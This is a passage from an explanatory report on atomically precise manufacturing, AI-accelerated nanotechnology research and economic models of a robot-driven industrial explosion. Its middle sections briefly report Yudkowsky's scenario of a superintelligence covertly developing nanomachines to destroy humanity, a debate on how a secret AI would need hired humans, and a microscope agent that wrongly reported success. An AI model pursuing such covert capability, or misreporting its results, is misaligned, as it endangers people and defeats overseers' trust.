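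No other laboratory appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. A replication would require the special molecules, the silicon probes and a suitable microscope. There has also been little outside comment. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) welcomed the May paper as a step forward but said the work was not yet a molecular assembler. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a longer assessment, says the experiments lend "substantial support" to Drexler's side of the argument with Smalley. Biostasis is a cryonics publication whose readers hope such technology will one day repair frozen bodies, but its assessment still lists independent replication, reloading of tools and parallel operation as open questions.

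The results are detailed and consistent enough to take seriously. The counts include failures, and changing one atom in the tool, along with the tool's legs, changed the outcome as its designers intended. However, a company reported these success rates for its own product, and no other group has repeated the work yet.

### The distance to a factory

Five donations in a row are all correct about 5% of the time at a success rate of 54%, and about 70% of the time at 93%. Even at 93%, a thousand in a row would all be correct only about three times in 10³² tries.

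Those odds assume that the first mistake ruins the product. If the operators could spot and undo every failure, a thousand placements would take about 1,850 attempts at a 54% success rate, or about 1,075 at 93%, plus the repairs. Error correction makes a hopeless task feasible, though slow, and matters more than a few extra percentage points of reliability. CBN has begun to correct errors. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the team saw it and removed it with another tool. In a solid object, however, later layers would soon hide a mistake, because this kind of microscope images only the surface.

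Even the perfect scores are weak evidence that a reaction is reliable enough for a factory. A run of 100 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%. The simplest diamond-building machine in Drexler's plans could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. Showing with 95% confidence that a reaction is that reliable would take about 300 million operations without a failure, or about 570 years at one operation a minute.

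Speed is an even bigger problem. A single machine placing one atom a minute would need over 300,000 years to build a cubic micrometre of diamond (1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms), about the volume of a small bacterium. This rate is assumed, and is probably generous because operators often stop to take images. Drexler assumes that each of his devices would place atoms at least 60 million times faster.

If each tool placed one atom a minute, about 125 million tools working at once could build the cube in a day. CBN's present arrangement is poorly suited to this, because many tools take turns at a single build site. A parallel machine would need many build sites, each aligned with its own tool to within a fraction of an atom's width. Barrera and colleagues have made arrays of silicon probes about four micrometres apart, to check that heating gives them clean tops. But the tools land on the wafer at random,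 so a rigid array could not line up with many of them at once.

Each tool also works only once, so building the cube would use up about 90 billion of them, at two carbon atoms each. If every tool needs a clear patch 100 nanometres square to keep its image from overlapping its neighbour's, the tools would cover nine square centimetres. A practical factory would have to reload its tools, as Drexler's designs do.

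Part of the operators' work may be easier to automate. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Automation would save time on each step, but each microscope would still build only one thing at a time.

According to Biostasis, CBN's next step is to place carbon groups that include hydrogen. Some of these have two different ends, so the operators would have to control their orientation as well as their position. The Nanofactory Collaboration says the first known attempt to describe a complete experimental path to a working nanofactory was published in 2025.

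### Proteins, DNA and molecular machines

The soft route, which starts with biological materials, has the opposite strengths. In DNA origami, for example, researchers mix one long strand of DNA with a couple of hundred short ones, which stick to it at chosen places and fold it into a shape, typically about 100 nanometres across. Each shape contains several hundred thousand atoms, and a tenth of a millilitre of a dilute (one-nanomolar) solution holds about 60 billion copies. Making many copies in parallel, the hardest problem for CBN, takes almost no extra work.

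Recent work has made origami larger and more reliable. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a digest of the field, reports new design rules from the University of Texas at Austin that make the folding faster and raise its yield. It also describes a computational method for designing "crisscross" structures about a micrometre across, which researchers assemble by laying many DNA rods over one another.

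Protein design has advanced further, largely because of AI. Brevix describes a *Nature* paper in which researchers at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design used an AI model called RFdiffusion to design antibodies that attach to a chosen spot on a target. Antibodies bind with flexible loops that are hard to design. The team screened many candidates in yeast, then used electron microscopy to confirm that some had attached as planned, including to an influenza protein and a bacterial toxin. The institute's David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. In May 2026 he and his colleagues reported proteins that assemble themselves into large hollow cages, fitting together in pentagons and hexagons as in many virus shells. Brevix had not confirmed whether that work had passed peer review.

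Synthetic molecular machines are less advanced, but one recent result is closer to manufacturing. Kluifhooft and colleagues used a molecular motor, which turns in only one direction, to help make a rotaxane, a ring threaded onto a rod. Most artificial molecular machines have only moved, but this one helped build another molecule.

None of these systems can yet follow changing instructions to build a rigid object. The sequence of a protein or DNA strand fixes the final shape in advance, so a new product needs new strands or a new protein. The products are also still soft and mostly need water. The attachment points on DNA origami are usually about five nanometres apart, while the crude printer that Drexler proposes as a first step, which nobody has built, would place blocks about one nanometre apart.

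### Who pays for the work

CBN Nano Technologies belongs to the same group as the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports and wants security features that forgers cannot copy. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) promised C$40 million towards CBN's C$220 million project, which it said would be the first in the world to carry out atomically precise manufacturing "on a commercial scale". The largest carbon pattern in CBN's May 2026 paper had 18 atoms.

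Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces the project to Nanofactory Corporation, which was operating by 2008 and which the banknote company bought in 2017. For years CBN's scientists filed patents instead of publishing papers, and their first preprint on the molecular tools appeared only in August 2025. Nanofactory Corporation already existed when Open Philanthropy reported in 2015 that it knew of no focused effort towards APM. The firm's patents and public funding were hardly secret, but the case illustrates that a lack of papers is weak evidence that nobody is working on the problem.

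Other direct support is smaller or has narrower aims. The Foresight Institute gives grants for molecular nanotechnology. Zyvex Labs, a company in Texas, sells equipment for removing hydrogen from silicon in precise patterns, mainly for quantum devices. Research on proteins and DNA receives far more money, mostly from general budgets for biology and medicine, such as those of the US National Institutes of Health and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that employs Baker. Little of it is meant for building factories.

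Some well-funded companies have names that suggest atomic precision their machines do not have. Atomic Machines, a Californian start-up, has raised $250 million for a system it calls the Matter Compiler. According to The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay*, the company claims features down to a few micrometres, which is thousands of atoms across. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a printer that deposits extremely thin layers of material at chosen spots. The printer is useful for testing new chip materials, but it does not control where each atom goes.

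## How much AI could speed up nanotechnology

AI speeds up research most when all the work can be done on a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in pure mathematics and parts of computer science, a computer can hold the problem, the proposed answers and the decisive check, so no experiment interrupts the work. In nanotechnology, researchers eventually have to make a physical sample and examine it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in checking results. The speedup in nanotechnology depends largely on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for equipment.

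### The research cycle

Researchers choose a target, design something that might meet it, simulate the design, make it, measure the result, revise the plan and repeat the process.

Choosing a target takes reading and judgement but hardly any laboratory time, and AI can already do much of the reading. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes Coscientist, a 2023 system built on GPT-4 that searched the internet and technical documentation, planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment.

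Within nanotechnology, AI has changed design the most. Models such as AlphaFold predict the folded shape of a protein from its sequence. Generative models do the reverse, proposing new proteins to fit a wanted shape or function. Both kinds learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures, which experimenters took decades to measure. Nobody has made molecular-scale diamond gears or bearings, so no such archive exists for them, and an AI designing them would have to rely on simulation.

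Simulation is difficult because nobody can exactly solve the quantum equations for bonding for more than a few atoms. Chemists mostly use an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure with ten times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as long. A learned force field is far faster. It is a neural network trained on many DFT results to estimate the forces between atoms in new arrangements. However, it is unreliable for arrangements unlike those it was trained on, and it reproduces any errors in the DFT calculations.

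The two bonds that compete in CBN's carbon-placing experiments are so close in strength that an error of about 1% could reverse the prediction. Both have strengths above 5 eV, and the gap between them is 0.06 eV in the calculations by Cowie and colleagues, who used conventional quantum chemistry, and 0.03 eV in those by Blue and colleagues. For the company's redesigned tool, which never failed in its trials, the gap is about 0.3 eV. Rough calculations can therefore be good enough if designers choose reactions where the gap is large.

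Once researchers start making things, physical processes begin to take up most of the time. In a "self-driving laboratory", software picks the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* gives the example of A-Lab, which combines computed predictions, data from past papers and machine learning with robots that make solid materials. The robots can work around the clock, but a furnace still takes hours to heat and cool a sample, and cells typically need about a day to produce a designed protein.

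Measurement can be just as slow. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work by Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham. It mentions a single grid of force measurements over a layer of molecules that took 29 hours, and faster thinking would not have shortened that time.

To revise the plan, the software in a self-driving laboratory can score each possible experiment by how useful its result is likely to be and how much it should teach, minus its cost and risk. But someone has to interpret the last result correctly first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes the physical event, the instrument's measurement, the processed data and the scientific claim, and errors can arise between any two of them. In 2013, researchers published microscope images that seemed to show hydrogen bonds between molecules.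 Moriarty's group saw similar lines in its own images and had calculations to explain them. A simple model later reproduced nearly all of the effect by letting the end of the probe shift as it scanned. An AI that had read the earlier papers might also have mistaken the lines for images of hydrogen bonds.

### AI agents at the microscope

The quality of a scanning tunnelling microscope's images depends on the last few atoms of its needle, which the operator cannot see. Operators reshape the needle by tapping it on the surface or applying voltage pulses, then take another image to check whether that helped. This can take an expert hours. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the job to AI agents after a human expert had taught them how to use the instrument.

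An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol restored a deliberately damaged needle in 70.8 minutes without help. Another, running on Claude Opus 5, took 116 minutes on a microscope with a jammed positioning motor, a fault the researchers had told it about. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed with the same instructions. Luck also played a part, since in the Claude run one voltage pulse spoiled the needle and the next, identical pulse sharpened it.

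The agents did worse with faults they had not been told about. When the researchers fitted a bent needle, the agent wrongly reported success, then tried everything it could and stopped without finding the cause. The human expert who took over could not get a good image either. In another run, an agent failed after 222 minutes because it could not find a clean patch of surface. A person then turned the sample by 120 degrees, which software could not do, and the agent finished 29 minutes later.

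This handful of runs on one instrument suggests that AI can take over a skilled and tedious job, but the microscope still has to make every scan. Agents could greatly increase output by working all night or running twenty microscopes at once, but they still couldn't get a needle ready in a minute.

### The case for a large speed-up

Drexler argues that the difficulty of designing proteins held back his soft route for 40 years, and that AI has now removed this obstacle. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he expects design to be the bottleneck again in later stages, and the pace of progress to depend again on AI. If he is right, AI can speed up most of the remaining work.

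Drexler also says that existing software for molecular dynamics, which calculates how atoms move, can easily model the machinery. This is more convincing for bearings and gears, whose bonds stay intact, than for tools that make or break bonds, because simulating those reactions requires quantum calculations. His wider case about AI does not depend on nanotechnology, which he calls less important than it might seem because AI-driven advances in robotics, production and research would have broadly similar consequences.

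Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could use the molecular machinery of living things to develop far stronger nanomachines with few experiments. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal notes that Yudkowsky presents this as a "lower bound" on what such an AI could do when he argues about how it might destroy humanity.

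The claim is more plausible than it may sound, because an engineer only needs to find some designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, not to predict everything in nature. A superintelligence might find many such designs that people have missed. Good judgement about what to test also matters a great deal when there are too many options to try. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate of about 10³³ potentially interesting drug-like molecules. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

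The same paper explains that good judgement may not be enough, because decisive experiments are often slow and expensive and each discovery tends to build on earlier ones. CBN's redesigned tool fits this pattern. It had a wide margin, but its designers had learned from nearly 200 trials how the original tool behaved. For Yudkowsky's claim to hold, an AI would have to skip most of those trials, and do so for many different reactions in a row. No AI has done anything like this outside areas such as protein design, where many measurements already existed.

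### titotal's investigation

titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations, wanted to know how far anyone had got with the technology Yudkowsky had in mind. The closest real research was diamond mechanosynthesis, which the Nanofactory Collaboration had pursued since the early 2000s. The group had hoped to have working mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and parallel production by 2023. As far as titotal could tell, every publication it listed was theoretical or computational. Only one team of experimenters had joined, and it was Moriarty's.

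titotal went through one of the theoretical papers in detail. It proposed a tool made of diamond-like cages that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The simulated tool was stable on its own, but two of them could fuse if they met, or one could tear hydrogen off the other. Getting the carbon to bond to the diamond was easy. The trouble came when the tool withdrew, because leaving the carbon behind took more energy than pulling it off again. In a simulation of the movement, the version with germanium failed four times out of five, and the version with silicon failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and concluded that the germanium tool would always work. titotal found this hard to believe but did not feel qualified to rule it out.

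These papers thus gave success rates of 20% and 100% for much the same operation, and only an experiment could have settled which was closer. Moriarty told titotal that there wasn't one because diamond was so difficult to work with. In ten months, his team got only a few blurry images of it with an atomic force microscope, which senses the force on its probe. When a probe loses its sharp end on silicon, a voltage pulse or a push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon mostly needs heating to about 1,200 °C and cooling again. The team switched to silicon and used the probe to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

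None of the calculations had revealed this problem, which titotal described as the kind of practical obstacle that theorists easily miss and outsiders could hardly predict. He thought AI would help with coding, some quantum calculations and the tuning of microscope tips. But high-quality simulations could take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. A fully automated laboratory might avoid these delays, but the AI would have to build it without nanotechnology, which would be a huge project in itself. He guessed that Drexler-style nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

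When titotal asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said we were "a long, long, loooong way" from it. He said nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a basic three-dimensional structure, because picking atoms up and dropping them is much harder than sliding them across a surface.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the post had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could develop atomically precise manufacturing in a few years. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce it within a lifetime. He expected the superintelligences to have plenty of clever ideas, so their progress would be limited by either experimental data or computing power. He also thought people could do physical work for the AI, and that with a cooperative country's support, an automated laboratory might take less than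 a year to build, and no more than a few years.

titotal still doubted it. He did not think a million superintelligences would all cooperate, and he thought an AI working in secret would face a dilemma. If it hired people to do the experiments, they would work at human speed, and if it wanted to do without them, it would first need people to build the automated laboratory. Kokotajlo answered that he had never assumed secrecy, which he agreed would slow things down.

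They also disagreed about the material. Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like materials is physically possible at about 80%, or 95% if it could be made of anything. titotal put the chance for diamond at between 0 and 10%. He agreed that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, but had no idea how much more impressive. Kokotajlo's wild guess was a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory and only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond. He said he had made the number up and thought titotal had done the same. Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" machines because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a route to diamond.

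A commenter called Muireall pointed out that giving up diamond would also mean giving up much of its stiffness. Softer machines would behave more like living cells, where steps often fail and a lot of machinery repairs the damage. Such machines could be just as hard to design, and for most products they would have difficulty competing with ordinary chemical plants.

The replies are right that titotal judged one route and extrapolated from a small, underfunded human effort. He said that his main analysis covered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion. His history of that effort is good evidence of the kinds of obstacles to expect, but much weaker evidence of how fast a far more capable researcher would overcome them. Still, advocates had worked out the diamond route in more detail than any other, so if it ran into unforeseen trouble, routes that exist only in outline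 probably will too. Ben Snodin, who has studied the risks of advanced nanotechnology, took a middle position in the same discussion. He expected the technology to arrive relatively late in a period of AI-driven progress, but thought that might still be soon in calendar years.

### What has changed since 2023

CBN's experiments have made some of titotal's factual claims out of date. He wrote that depositing one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had "turned out to be too hard", and that the next problem would be placing another beside it. CBN has now done both, with success rates above 90%. He also described diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead", although CBN was working on mechanosynthesis at the time.

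CBN overcame Moriarty's difficulties by using replaceable molecular needles and working on silicon. The iodine caps on its tools also help with titotal's worry that the tools would ruin each other, although CBN has not tried packing them densely. None of this required an AI breakthrough. Neither of CBN's 2026 papers reports using AI to design the tools, and titotal had already suggested that the earlier researchers should also have looked at silicon.

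His point about diamond itself still stands, because CBN has not worked on a diamond surface. Moriarty's remark about three-dimensional structures now needs some qualification. CBN's four-carbon chains rise above the silicon around them, and Alonso Perez and colleagues describe building small metal clusters by transferring atoms from a probe. These structures are very simple and a long way from a working machine part.

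titotal's account of AI is partly out of date. In 2023 he said that AI helped his own research mainly with coding and writing bureaucratic applications. Three years later, AI agents can prepare a microscope needle, one of the uses Moriarty had suggested for machine learning. titotal also joked that no AI could work out that a careless colleague was contaminating the samples. This point holds up better, since the agents tested by Cheng and colleagues struggled with much the same kind of hidden fault.

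### The bottleneck in numbers

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work in which human thought is the slow part. In nanotechnology, the slow part would more likely be laboratory work. The table shows what happens to a ten-year project if AI does its share of the work 100 times faster.

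| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Time for a ten-year project | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 4.1 years | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 1.1 years | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 10 weeks | 100 times |

If the share is 60%, replacing this AI with one a million times faster than people would save only about three more weeks. Raising the share to 90% or 99% would matter much more, but that means automating or avoiding laboratory work. Nobody has measured the share for nanotechnology, and it probably differs between routes. Protein designers can order many candidates at once and test them in days, so AI should help them more than it helps someone who places atoms one at a time in a cold vacuum.

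Running experiments in parallel would shorten some of the remaining work. In the 60% case, the laboratory work takes four years. If half of it could be split among ten identical instruments, the project would take about 2.3 years instead of 4.1. With a hundred instruments it would still take about 2.1 years, because each experiment in the other half depends on the result of the one before. The extra instruments would also take time to build.

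Choosing experiments better would shorten both halves. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a measure called the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a goal divided by the number an algorithm needs. With a factor of four, the four years of laboratory work would shrink to one, and the whole project would take about 13 months. With ten instruments as well, it would take about seven months, or roughly a sixteenth of the original time. But the factor depends heavily on the reference method, because it is much easier to need a quarter as many experiments as random guessing than a quarter as many as a good chemist.

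AI could also try more approaches in parallel, without making any of them faster. If twenty routes to a nanofactory each had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 64%. In reality the chances would not be independent. For example, if stiff machines could not be built from soft ones, every route that starts with proteins would fail at the same point.

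## How fast automated factories could multiply

Ordinary industry could start copying itself without nanotechnology. Existing mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations can together make nearly everything needed to build more of the same, but they need people to run them. If AI and robots did that work, growth would depend on how quickly existing kinds of machinery can produce more machinery, which can be estimated from government statistics. Two such estimates, from 2025 and 2026, both put the doubling time at roughly a year, though many economists expect much slower growth.

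### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, expect it to begin with AI directing human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch each task, give instant advice and coordinate thousands of people on one project. This needs only better AI, so it could start before good robots exist. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it would raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: twice as much output from each worker, three times as much from better-run firms, and twice as many manual workers once AI has taken over office jobs.

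That guess looks high. The best firms owe part of their lead to location, pricing and equipment, which good advice can't give other firms. Damon Binder uses US statistics in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Manual workers also far outnumber office workers worldwide, as a reader of Forethought's note pointed out, so there may not be enough people to double the manual workforce. Better workers would still need machines, and Binder's figures suggest that running every US plant every hour of the week would roughly double output, so most of a tenfold rise would have to come from new equipment.

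In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories can build more robots and factories without people. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, but other shapes would probably replace them as the equipment changed. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. The third stage is nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks.

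They expect this to start later than an intelligence explosion and move more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost at once, but even with a perfect robot design it would still have to build each robot.

### The two-year starting point

The one-year estimate for robots starts from a simple ratio. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus what they bought from other firms. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, replacing the original stock would take

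5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought gives both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions. Binder, who also uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data, values all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion. The error does not affect the ratio.

The doubling time is 2.1 years only if the new machines stand idle until the stock has doubled. If each one starts producing as soon as it is finished, the stock grows at 48% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in 1.4 years. Wear and tear lengthens the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar also raise their estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and because the ratio leaves out the cost of labour, which is roughly half the total. But they note that automated plants could run day and night, and they think very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two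 to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar also made a second estimate, based on how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do about $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But growth at that speed would also require building new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years before allowing for cheaper AI labour.

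Neither method is precise. The note's main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The larger weakness is that manufacturers depend on other industries. A car plant needs electricity, ore and railways, and power stations need far more capital per dollar of output than most factories do. A better estimate has to include the whole supply chain.

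### An economy that makes only machines

Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses input-output tables in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). These tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

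The tables divide the US economy of 2017 into 398 industries. Binder added data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how fast they wear out. He then calculated the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce its capital if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann, who also worked out the logic of self-replicating machines, devised this calculation too. In a steadily growing economy,

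x − Ax − Dx = gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the part used up in making other goods, such as the steel that goes into cars, and Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment. What remains on the left can become new capital. Bx is the capital needed to produce x, so the growth rate g is new capital divided by existing capital.

The equation is easy to solve for a single industry. Suppose the industry makes $100 of goods a year with $50 of equipment, uses $50 of those goods as materials and spends $10 on repairs and replacement. The remaining $40 buys new equipment, so the growth rate g is 40/50, or 0.8 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months (the doubling time is 0.693/g). With 398 industries, a computer has to find the mix of output that gives the highest g.

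In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output in today's economy to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Shops, housing and most services shrink or disappear because they do not help to make more machines.

Binder then added costs one at a time. The table gives the growth rate for three levels of plant use. "Emergency" means staffing every plant around the clock, as in a war, but still stopping for maintenance. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between that level and running every hour of the week.

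| Assumption added | Today's hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week | Doubling time (emergency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
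| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing make little difference in the second row because Binder assumes they are cheap. He puts a robot body at $30,000 and has a $425,000 share of a data centre supplying enough computing to match the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The second figure relies on a 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand. The assumed costs matter more than Binder suggests. He writes in his August article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own series such a rise cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to a year and a half, though the economy would still grow extremely fast.

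The third row is also fairly mild. A growing economy would run short of cheap oil after about two doublings, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. When Binder models an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs, the rate drops from 0.79 to 0.45, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. If building delays reduced the solar rate by the same proportion as in the table, the doubling time would be about 1.8 years, assuming no consumption.

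The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which is short but plausible. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and because materials arrive throughout a project, the average piece sits idle for only about half the construction time.

The last row depends on politics as much as on economics. Binder uses a standard model of how a society weighs consumption now against consumption later. A country might save far more than in this model if it were in an arms race, or less if it put current living standards first.

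The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 17 other rich countries. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures are distorted, he found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### Getting there from today

These growth rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no real economy has. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to reach that mix if full automation became possible tomorrow and people kept consuming at least as much as they do now.

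Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities would grow slowest, because they are a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Since everything needs energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. With emergency staffing and no delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years. If half of all output goes to consumption and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more.

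Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because most are already in use and spare houses are poorly suited to industrial uses such as foundries.

Even on Binder's assumptions, the first few years after full automation would look like an investment boom. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, which would make physical goods more expensive for a while. Factories might hire more people until there were enough robots to replace them.

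### Faster than a year

Binder's basic calculation assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose because labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. He has also estimated the effect of changing these methods without any new inventions. Factories could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. They could rely more on robots and less on specialised machinery, just as factories in 1947 relied more on workers. They could also buy less durable equipment. If an economy doubles every year, the machines it starts with make up less than a thousandth of its stock after ten years, so there is little point in building them to last thirty.

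Together these changes raise his central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end is better supported, because automated factories clearly don't need offices for workers, but the limits on how flimsy equipment could be came from an AI model, Claude, without supporting measurements.

Energy supply would be harder to speed up. A reader of Forethought's note objected that a solar panel takes time to collect the energy needed to make another panel, and that no solar-powered factory can double faster than that. Today's large solar installations take about a year to collect the energy used to make them. Binder accepts that energy is the biggest bottleneck, but calculates that a very light system, built to last one year instead of 25, could take only about ten days. His design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

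Growth accelerates only if robots become steadily easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar studied how costs fall as production rises in other industries and concluded that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three would then last six months each, the three after those three months each, and so on. After about five and a half years, there would be 4,096 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling roughly every three weeks.

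This calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The industries behind those cost curves took years or decades to cut their costs, while engineers studied failures and designed better products. When the stock doubles every three weeks, there are only three weeks to learn from each generation before the next one outnumbers it. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that if even one type of equipment failed to get cheaper, it could hold back everything else.

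### Flies, rats and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling times. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to be directed to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast robots could ever multiply.

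One reader asked why evolution should set the limit, since machines can outrun cheetahs. That is a fair objection, but animals have an advantage that machines would lack. A fly eats sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have already made. It doesn't have to smelt ore or build power stations, so its closure is low.

Duckweed grows from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it can double in days. But it can only make more duckweed, while a self-replicating industry would have to produce steel, motors and computer chips, some of which need temperatures no organism survives. Living things show that physics allows very fast copying. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a system could copy itself if it could also make everything a modern economy makes, and no evidence about whether engineers could build such a system.

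### Why many economists expect far less

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize that year, forecast that AI would add only about 1% to US GDP over a decade. He estimated what share of tasks AI could profitably take over and how much money it would save on each. Binder complains that this effectively assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. AI has since advanced well beyond that level, so the forecast is now a poor guide to what AI can do. But Acemoglu was estimating the value of a limited amount of automation, while Binder asks what would follow if machines did everything.

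The two also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, which can grow much faster than GDP. If factories made a hundred times as many goods and sold each for a hundredth of the price, people would spend no more on goods than before, and a growing share of their money would go on things that had not become cheaper, such as haircuts and childcare. Physical quantity is the better measure for questions about weapons or military strength.

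Standard growth theory does not rule out Binder's result. Once machines can do all the work, output depends only on the amount of capital, and the economy grows at

g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output reinvested, A is yearly output per dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek covered models of this kind in a 2023 survey, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists their work among the estimates that agree with its own if automation is complete. With the US manufacturing ratio of 0.48 for A, and assuming that 8% of capital wears out each year, reinvesting everything gives growth of 0.40 a year. Reinvesting half gives only 0.16, and the doubling time goes from 1.7 years to 4.3. In this model full automation allows fast growth at a steady rate. It takes continuing improvement in A, or in the cost of capital, to turn steady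 growth into an accelerating explosion.

A more serious objection concerns the tasks that machines cannot do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that production is a chain of complementary steps, so its weakest links limit total output. In their model, output is about 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become visible after 2100.

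Binder replies that weak links would limit growth later than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Growth on that scale would take about five years at a doubling time of 1.2 years, and he expects the last tasks to be automated by then.

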